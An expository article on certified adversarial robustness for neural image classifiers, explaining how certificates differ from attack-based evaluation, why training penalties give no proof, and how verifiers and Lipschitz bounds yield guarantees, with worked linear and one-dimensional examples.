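# Certified Adversarial Robustness for Neural Classifiers

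## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the class a classifier predicts for a particular input. Such proofs are useful because a neural network that recognises photographs very accurately may still give a wrong answer when someone adjusts the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certificate holds against every attack within the stated size, including those not yet invented.

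A classifier here is a function $F$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one score per class, often called a logit in papers. The score of class $j$ is $F_j(x)$, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The network receives an image as a list of numbers. MNIST, the field's simplest benchmark, contains handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers normally divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. All distances below are on that scale.

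### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found a barely visible change of this kind for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but the classifier still recognised 51% of them. Perturbations tailored to the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

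Security researchers had come to the problem separately. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated evasion of a trained classifier as an optimisation problem and used this approach to get malicious PDF files past detectors. After several years of defences and counter-attacks, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived the first formal guarantees for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) list seven provable defences from the next two years, four of them deterministic and three based on random noise.

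To say that a change is small, one has to choose a way of measuring it. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the $d$ pixel values. The two usual measures, in the notation of Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, are the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change:

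$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in the chosen norm. The most common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, in the L-infinity norm. Within this ball, an attacker can raise or lower every channel of every pixel by up to eight grey levels at once. An L2 radius limits the combined size of the changes. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker can move one value by 127 grey levels and leave the rest unchanged, or move all 3,072 values by about two levels each. A radius therefore means little without its norm. The corners of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lie at an L2 distance of 1.74 from $x$, well outside an L2 ball of radius 0.5.

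### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. The attacker starts at a random point of the ball and computes the gradient of the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the network loses confidence in the correct class $y$. The gradient shows which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss. For the L-infinity norm, each step is

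$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball. The attacker repeats this many times, often from several starting points. AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein assembled, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and climb different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the closest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the scores, no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The suite remains a popular yardstick: *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it to measure robustness on 1,024 images per model.

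Each of these methods examines a finite number of points in a ball that contains infinitely many. Biggio and colleagues warned that gradient descent can stop at a local minimum without evading the classifier. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient search usually comes close to the highest loss on the networks they tried, but they conceded that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst input.

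On other networks the search misses most adversarial examples. Croce and Hein report a defended CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under one of their two PGD variants and 0.00% under the other. They traced a similar failure in another network to rounding. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 deterministic defended networks in their study had lower accuracy than published, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

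### What a certificate adds

A proof has to cover the entire ball. The useful quantity is the margin, the score of the predicted class $c$ minus the score of the runner-up:

$$m(x)=F_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(x).$$

With $c$ held fixed, if the minimum of the margin $m$ over the ball is positive, then the classifier predicts $c$ at every point in the ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a short proposition. Computing the minimum exactly is usually too hard, but a positive lower bound is enough, such as a proof that the margin never falls below 0.2.

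Attacks and certificates both bound the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that gets a different class. A successful attack finds such an input, so the distance is at most the size of that perturbation, while a certificate of radius $r$ proves that the distance is at least $r$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether the prediction is constant within a fixed radius, from certification, which finds a radius within which the prediction is provably constant.

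### The linear case, worked through

For a linear classifier the two sides meet, and the calculation fits in a few lines. Take two classes with scores $F_1(x)=w_1\cdot x+b_1$ and $F_2(x)=w_2\cdot x+b_2$, and suppose class 1 wins at $x$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $(w_1-w_2)\cdot\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can lower the margin by at most $\|w_1-w_2\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. Class 1 therefore keeps its lead for every perturbation shorter than

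$$r=\frac{F_1(x)-F_2(x)}{\|w_1-w_2\|_2}.$$

No larger radius is possible, because a perturbation of length $r$ along $-(w_1-w_2)$ reaches the boundary (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*).

Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w_1=(2,-1)$ and $w_2=(-1,3)$ and no constants $b$, and its input is a two-pixel image $x=(0.9,\,0.3)$. The scores are 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 for class 1 and −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 for class 2, so the margin is 1.5. The weight difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the certified L2 radius is 1.5/5 = 0.3. This radius is exact, because adding $\delta=(-0.18,\,0.24)$, which has length 0.3, gives the image (0.72, 0.54), where both classes score 0.90. Any further step in the same direction changes the prediction to class 2.

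For the L-infinity norm, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences, here 3 + 4 = 7. The radius is 1.5/7, about 0.214, or 54 whole grey levels. Hein and Andriushchenko prove the rule for all such norms at once.

Two points about the formula also apply to deep networks. First, a large margin does not by itself imply a large radius. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin, but the radius stays at 0.3 because the denominator doubles too. For a deep network, the denominator must be a proven limit on how fast the score difference can change near $x$, which a Lipschitz constant provides. Second, with more than two classes, the radius is the smallest ratio among all the rival classes, and that ratio may not belong to the runner-up. For example, a runner-up 1.5 points behind with a weight difference of length 5 is 0.3 away, while a third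 class 2 points behind with a weight difference of length 10 is only 0.2 away.

### Four kinds of accuracy

A certificate concerns one image. To grade a whole classifier, researchers count over a test set with known labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. True robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share that it gets right and for which no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. Nobody can usually compute that number, so papers report one of two substitutes. Certified accuracy is the share that is correct and has a certificate at $\varepsilon$. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that is still correct after a stated attack. They always fall in this order:

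$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{true robust}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust}\;\le\;\text{clean}.$$

The first inequality holds because a certificate is a proof: every image that counts as certified really is robust, provided that the certifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an image whose prediction some point in the ball would change. There may be robust images that the certifier could not prove, and these make the inequality strict. The second holds because an attack cannot find an adversarial example where there is none, so every truly robust image survives. The attack may also miss some fragile images, and those inflate the empirical figure. An attacker may always leave an image as it is, which gives the third. (Certificates that rest on random sampling hold only with a stated probability, and the first inequality then inherits that qualification.)

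Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.38% and its certified accuracy was 93.32%. The network's original paper had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of MNIST's 10,000 test images whose robustness is unknown. The original paper's weaker attack would have left about 300.

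Terminology varies between papers. Brau and colleagues call the certified share "certified robust accuracy", and Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, abbreviate the same quantity as CRA or VRA. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the verified share "empirical robust accuracy", a term that usually means accuracy measured under attack. Readers can avoid confusing the two by checking whether a number came from an attack or a proof.

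### Robust without a certificate, certified without being robust

The gap between certified and empirical accuracy is often far wider than 64 images, partly because robustness and certifiability are separate properties. Robustness means that the prediction stays the same everywhere in the ball, while certifiability depends on what someone can prove with the computation available. Brau and colleagues point out that neither implies the other.

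A network can be robust without a certificate, and the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images appears to be an example. They reported more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and three years later its accuracy was still 88.50% under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.3. But the training doesn't prove that the network is robust, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that networks trained this way are generally hard for verification software to handle. Without a proof, the only evidence of robustness is a long record of failed attacks, which can't establish it for certain.

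Linear classifiers are the opposite case. The formula above gives the exact radius for every image with very little computation, but the radii can be very small. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with a test error of 7.4%. An average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, about 16 grey levels, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. A much heavier penalty on the weights raised the distortion needed to 0.14, but it also raised the test error to 20%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also stresses that this weakness is not unique to deep networks.

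High dimension can make the robustness radius very small. Suppose the two weight vectors differ by 0.1 at each of MNIST's 784 pixels and the margin is again 1.5. The L2 length of the difference is 2.8, which gives a respectable L2 radius of 0.54. But the absolute differences sum to 78.4, so the L-infinity radius is only 0.019, or fewer than five grey levels.

### Stable is not the same as correct

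The definition of a certificate does not involve the true label. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate establishes that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. This classifier qualifies for a certificate of any radius at every point. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are also classified correctly, so the classifier would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

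A deployed system has no label for its input, which may already have been attacked. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who moves the input twice the distance to the boundary reaches (0.54, 0.78). Class 2 now wins by 1.80 to 0.30, a margin of 1.5, so the wrong answer has a valid certificate of radius 0.3. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked, and argue that certified models may offer "more security theater than actual security".

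The first half of that is right, but the second half is too strong if there is reason to believe the attacker's changes stay below some size $\varepsilon$. Suppose the certifier proves that the prediction is constant within $\varepsilon$ of the input it receives. The original image is within that distance, so the classifier would have given it the same answer, though that answer may still be a mistake the classifier makes without any attack. In the two-pixel example, the attacker changed the input by 0.6, so a user guarding against changes of that size would see that a certified radius of 0.3 is too small.

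The true label can also change inside the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius, some automatically and some by hand, so that people would read a different digit. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the hand-altered ones. Its certificates were valid, and they caused the errors by holding the prediction fixed while the digit changed. The radius was too large, since a shift of 0.4 can turn black into dark grey and white into light grey, leaving very little of the original contrast. At 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image lies inside the ball around every image, so any two images with certificates at that radius must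 have the same predicted class.

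## Why a training penalty does not give a guarantee

The linear classifier of the last section got its certificates directly from its weights. Deep networks offer no such formula, so most defences change the training instead, in the hope that a robust network comes out. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. A penalty-based defence adds a second term and minimises

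$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(x_i)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ measures how sensitive the network is to its input, and $\lambda$ sets how much sensitivity counts against accuracy.

### What the penalties measure

The simplest $\Omega$ is the size of the loss gradient at the training image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$. The worst $\delta$ in an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$ raises that estimate by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalise exactly this sum:

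$$\Omega(x)=\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1 .$$

Other input-gradient penalties use the squared L2 length of the gradient. A Jacobian penalty sums this over the gradients of the scores instead of using the gradient of the loss, giving $\sum_j\|\nabla F_j(x)\|_2^2$. Hein and Andriushchenko penalise only differences between scores, because adding the same function to every score changes no prediction. Their Cross-Lipschitz penalty averages $\|\nabla F_l(x)-\nabla F_m(x)\|_2^2$ over all pairs of classes.

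A gradient predicts the effect of $\delta$ well only where the loss is close to a straight line. Curvature penalties therefore punish a gradient that changes quickly near the image. A common form takes a small step $h$ in a direction $z$ that raises the loss and compares the gradients at the two ends, $\|\nabla_x L(x+hz,y)-\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2^2$. *SORA* (2026) names Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues among those who trained robust models with curvature penalties, in 2018. Local-linearity penalties search the whole ball for the point where the straight-line prediction is furthest off:

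$$\Omega(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x,y)\big| .$$

TRADES, a method from 2019, compares predictions and needs no gradient in its penalty. Write $p(x)$ for the class probabilities that the network computes from its scores. The penalty is

$$\Omega(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The ordinary loss looks after accuracy on clean images, the penalty keeps the prediction steady around them, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate.

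Parseval networks (2017) are trained with a penalty that depends on the weights but not the images. For each layer with weight matrix $W$, the penalty term is $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. When this term is zero, multiplying by $W$ preserves the length of every vector, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

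### Adversarial training

The other popular defence without a proof trains on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

PGD can miss the worst point in the ball, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum loss in the ball. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that minimising a lower bound can mislead the optimiser, because the objective looks best at weights where the attack does badly. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail.

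The second outcome is common when the attack takes little compute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes how networks trained on FGSM can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against the one-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%. Random starting points prevent this at moderate radii, and at larger ones researchers add local-linearity penalties. Training on multi-step PGD has a far better record, but it still minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

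### How well penalties now do against attacks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that a gradient penalty can be a good substitute for adversarial training on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, although such penalties had long been considered a poor one. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern vision network, with their penalty on unperturbed images only, and compared it with the same network trained on three-step PGD at a radius of 4/255. The columns with radii give accuracy under AutoAttack.

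| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time. However, penalties still add training time. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations for a network's output, penalties on curvature-related terms made training about four times slower than normal.

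The gradient penalty's effectiveness depended heavily on the choice of nonlinear unit. Most older image networks use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 6.82% under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and ReLUs. With GeLUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, it scored 30.00%. Adversarial training hardly depended on the unit, scoring 31.60% and 32.64% on the same two networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the optimiser has to differentiate the gradient to reduce it, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

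In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) penalise the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they compute from the weights and the pattern of active units instead of from input gradients. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The penalty takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. It matches 3-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's L2 length and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but falls behind each beyond those limits. Johnson and Rim state that they obtain no certificate, because they impose no condition from which one could follow.

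### A flat spot next to a cliff

All of these results are empirical robust accuracies, so they are upper bounds. A classifier with a single input shows how far a penalty can be from a proof. Let its margin be

$$m(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(100\,(x-0.05)\big).$$

The margin is 1 from $x=0$ to $x=0.05$. It then falls at a rate of 100 and reaches zero at $x=0.06$, beyond which the classifier predicts the other class. Suppose $x=0$ is a training point. The gradient there is zero, so an input-gradient penalty is zero at that point. A curvature penalty that compares this gradient with gradients at points less than 0.05 away is also zero. PGD started at $x=0$ never moves because the gradient is zero. If PGD starts at a random point in a ball of radius 0.1 instead, it begins on the sloped part only one time in four.

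Raghunathan and colleagues contrast two formulas that look almost the same. For an L-infinity ball, the gradient at $x$ gives an estimate of the lowest margin, while the largest gradient anywhere in the ball gives a proven floor:

$$\text{estimate: } m(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1,\qquad \text{floor: } m(x)-\varepsilon\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_1 .$$

The floor never exceeds the true margin because the margin can change only along the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which lies entirely in the ball. In the example, the estimate is 1 for every radius, even though the class flips just past 0.06. The floor is also 1 for any radius below 0.05, which is a valid certificate. At a radius of 0.055, the floor drops to 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, so it gives no certificate, although the true margin is still at least 0.5.

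A coarser proof uses one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, this constant is the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain. The same holds for this piecewise-linear margin, whose constant is 100. Dividing the margin at $x=0$ by this constant gives a radius of 1/100 = 0.01, which is correct but much smaller than the 0.05 from the local calculation or the true distance of 0.06.

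The example is artificial, but training can make networks more like it. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, defences that shrink the gradient at the training points produce loss surfaces with sharp curvature near those points.

### Training points, averages and trade-offs

The flat spot exposes a penalty that is local. Two other gaps would remain even if the function were perfectly smooth.

A training penalty acts on an average over the training points, but a certificate has to hold for an individual new image. A low average gradient over the training set does not limit the gradient at any particular test image, and an average can hide large differences between images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradients of an adversarially trained Swin Transformer on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries averaged 37.4 overall, 11.0 for the images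 that survived a PGD attack, and 75.9 for those that did not.

The optimiser also trades the penalty off against the loss, so no weight guarantees that the penalty will stay below a limit that a proof could use. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the weight on their penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.58% to 52.48% and clean accuracy fell from 77.78% to 76.20%.

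Some ways of lowering the penalty do not improve robustness. The two-pixel linear classifier from the last section had a margin of 1.5 and a certified L2 radius of 0.3. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its loss gradient has length $5/(1+e^{1.5})$, about 0.91. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the radius at 0.3, just as doubling them did, but shrinks the length of the loss gradient to $50/(1+e^{15})$, about 0.000015. An input-gradient penalty on the loss would therefore fall almost to zero.

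### Defences that hid their gradients

Useless gradients can also make a defence look strong when researchers test it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were said, without proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that no longer lead to adversarial examples even though those examples still exist.

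"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three reasons why an attacker could not get useful gradients from certain defences. Some defences contained a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. Others made random choices at test time, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. A third group ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

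Attackers can work around each of these obstacles to using gradients. If the defence applies a filter $g$ that changes images only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker computes the scores with $g$ but computes the gradient as if $g$ had done nothing. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but repeated steps still lead to an adversarial example. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against defences that run a long computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in new variables to avoid differentiating through that computation.

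These attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh, on MNIST, to 55%. Adversarial training, which did not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.031.

Most of the seven defences transformed the input or added randomness, so the study did not directly test penalties, but its warning signs apply to any defence. An evaluation is flawed if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the last check on their penalised network, and its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew. Hidden gradients are therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but a better attack might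 still exist.

### Networks that resist attack and proof alike

Attempts to prove a network robust after adversarial training can fail even when the network resists strong attacks. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained seven-layer networks and then tried to verify them with α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program. Their CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 2/255 had an accuracy of 88.67% on clean images and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. The result was the same for all five combinations of dataset and radius that they tried, including an MNIST network with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.1.

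This is evidence that the networks are hard to verify, not that they are weak. A complete verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, but it may also run out of time, which leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. If a network were weak, attacks would normally find its adversarial examples much sooner, and AutoAttack found none for 72.41% of the images. Verification is hard because of the number of cases to check. A ReLU that may be on or off within the ball can force the verifier to consider both possibilities, and adversarial training is not designed to keep such ReLUs rare.

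Melis and colleagues record the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero, but ten images are too few to establish this. If the verifier could handle a quarter of all test images, it would still fail on all ten of a random sample about 6% of the time. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another, at up to 1,000 seconds each, would take up to 116 days. The true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 72.41%. Melis and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design with verification in mind. Its certified accuracy was 65.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about three percentage points, but nobody can prove whether the first network is more or less robust than this one.

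Earlier work also suggests that the obstacle is the proof method. For some time, adversarially trained MNIST networks had certificates only for small radii such as 0.05. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter bound on the worst-case margin that accounts for how hidden units vary together. This bound gave the first non-trivial certificate at a radius of 0.1 for a moderate-size network of this kind, with no change to the training.

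### When a penalty does support a proof

A penalty can contribute to a certificate only if the penalised quantity is a sound upper bound on how far the margin can fall within the ball, and someone computes that bound for the trained network.

Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty does not meet the first condition, since it uses gradients at the training points. They therefore derived a separate bound for the certificate. For the L2 norm, their theorem guarantees that the prediction $c$ at $x$ survives every perturbation no longer than

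$$\min\left\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla F_c(x')-\nabla F_j(x')\|_2},\ R\right\},$$

for any choice of $R>0$. The hard part is the maximum in the denominator. They bounded it for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units whose slope increases with their input. If a unit has weights $u$, its input $u\cdot x$ can move by at most $R\|u\|_2$ within the ball, which limits its slope from above and below. Combining the worst values for all the units gives a proven cap on the gradient difference. A search over $R$ then finds the largest guaranteed radius.

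The penalty is used to make that cap smaller and the certificates larger, but the proof would also be valid for a network trained without it. Hein and Andriushchenko also found that this local bound gave radii up to eight times larger than a bound obtained by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. However, the computation the local bound requires grows rapidly with the number of layers.

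In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues went further and made the bound itself the penalty. For two classes and one hidden layer, every perturbation in the L-infinity ball satisfies

$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big[D\,\lambda^{+}_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0)\Big].$$

Here $M$ is a $D\times D$ matrix that depends only on the network's weights, $\lambda^{+}_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue (or zero if all are negative), and $c$ is now a list of $D$ auxiliary numbers. The inequality holds for every choice of $c$. Training adjusts $c$ along with the weights to make the bracket small, and the bracket's final value is a valid bound for every input. A poor trade-off between the bracket and the loss can weaken the certificates but cannot make them false. On MNIST the resulting network had 4.2% clean error, and the certificate showed that no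 L-infinity attack of radius 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

The penalty in Parseval networks only brings each layer close to orthogonal, so a certificate must use the layer constants computed after training. Suppose each of ten layers still stretches some direction by 5%, and the units between them stretch nothing. The product of the layer constants is then $1.05^{10}$, about 1.63. For an L2 certificate, Brau and colleagues divide the margin by $\sqrt2$ times the network's Lipschitz constant. With a margin of 1, anyone who assumes that the penalty worked perfectly would claim a radius of 0.71, but the computed constants support only 0.43. The smaller radius is a valid certificate, though usually a pessimistic one. Johnson and Rim point out that the product is exact only when the directions that successive layers stretch most line up, and generally they do not. Later designs either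 include the computed bound in training, as GloRo networks do, or use exactly orthogonal layers.

A proven bound on the margin's curvature also makes the gradient at a single point usable in a proof. If $K$ bounds the curvature throughout the L2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, the margin in that ball is at least $m(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x)\|_2-\tfrac12K\varepsilon^2$. *SORA* cites 2020 work by Singla and Feizi that uses second-order information to improve certifiable robustness. Measuring the curvature at a few points during training does not provide such a bound. In the one-dimensional example, the slope jumps at 0.05, so no finite $K$ exists for a ball that reaches past that point.

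Certified training also changes the loss. In its basic form, it replaces the lower bound on the worst-case loss used in adversarial training with an upper bound, often computed by interval arithmetic. Melis and colleagues note that the best recent methods instead combine attacks with interval bounds, producing an approximation that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The certificates remain valid because they come from a verifier that analyses the finished weights, regardless of how they were trained.

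## Choosing what to guarantee

The first step in certifying a classifier is to decide what the certificate should prove. A CIFAR-10 network with 65% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and a road-sign classifier with 60% certified accuracy against stickers have similar scores, but they resist very different attacks. The meaning of a score also depends on whether the proof covers one image or an average over many, and whether it holds with certainty or only with high probability.

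### A test set or an incoming image

Researchers compute most published certificates before deployment, on test images with known labels. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an attacker may change every future image by up to $\varepsilon$ in an ℓp norm, such as L2 or L-infinity, accuracy on the attacked images is at least the certified accuracy on clean images from the same source. The theorem assumes that the true label never changes within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image, so it does not apply at radii as large as 0.4 on MNIST. A test set also gives only an estimate of the certified accuracy over all future images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, an estimate from 10,000 random images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

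An operator may instead want a certificate for each unlabelled image as it arrives. The classifier then returns a prediction if the certifier succeeds at $\varepsilon$ and abstains otherwise. Any prediction it returns matches the one it would give for the original image, as long as the attacker stays within $\varepsilon$. The certifier has to be fast enough to run on every input, and Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the classifier less useful by altering images so that it abstains.

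Certifying inputs that may already have been attacked requires a larger robust radius around the original image than certifying clean test images. If the original is robust only up to $\varepsilon$, an attacker can move it almost to the decision boundary, where the remaining radius is too small to be useful. For every copy perturbed by up to $\varepsilon$ to be robust at $\varepsilon$ itself, the original must be robust at $2\varepsilon$.

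### A radius or a verdict

Certifying a radius for each image gives more information than checking robustness at one fixed radius. A "yes" at 2/255 does not show whether the nearest adversarial example is just outside the ball or ten times further away. With a radius for each image, a researcher can run the test set once and then find the certified accuracy at any $\varepsilon$ by counting the correctly classified images whose radius is larger than $\varepsilon$.

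Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can approximate the radius by repeatedly halving a search interval. To search between 0 and 8/255, the user first tries 4/255, then 6/255 if the verifier certifies that radius or 2/255 if it doesn't. Four calls narrow the radius to within half a grey level. The search is quick if each call takes a second, but slow if each takes several minutes.

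The meaning of a failed certificate also depends on the verifier. If a complete verifier finishes without a proof, it has found a counterexample, so the image is vulnerable. An incomplete verifier may fail on a robust image because its bounds are too loose. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Mangal and colleagues report that the best verifiers in a 2021 competition needed as much as five minutes per instance to settle up to 80% of instances for one small, adversarially trained network.

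Incomplete certifiers look better when the network's designer can adapt the network to them. A crude bound loses little if training has made it nearly exact for that network. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by their co-author Klas Leino, which shows that whenever differently labelled images lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, some function classifies every image correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to the true distance to the boundary. The result does not show that training can find such a function.

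### What the probability refers to

Lipschitz bounds and verifiers give deterministic certificates, which guarantee that the prediction cannot change if the mathematics and the software are right. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and estimates how the votes would split over all possible noise. An unlucky sample can make the winning class look stronger than it is and produce a false certificate. For a fixed image, the probability of this error is over the certifier's random noise, and users normally keep it at or below 0.1%.

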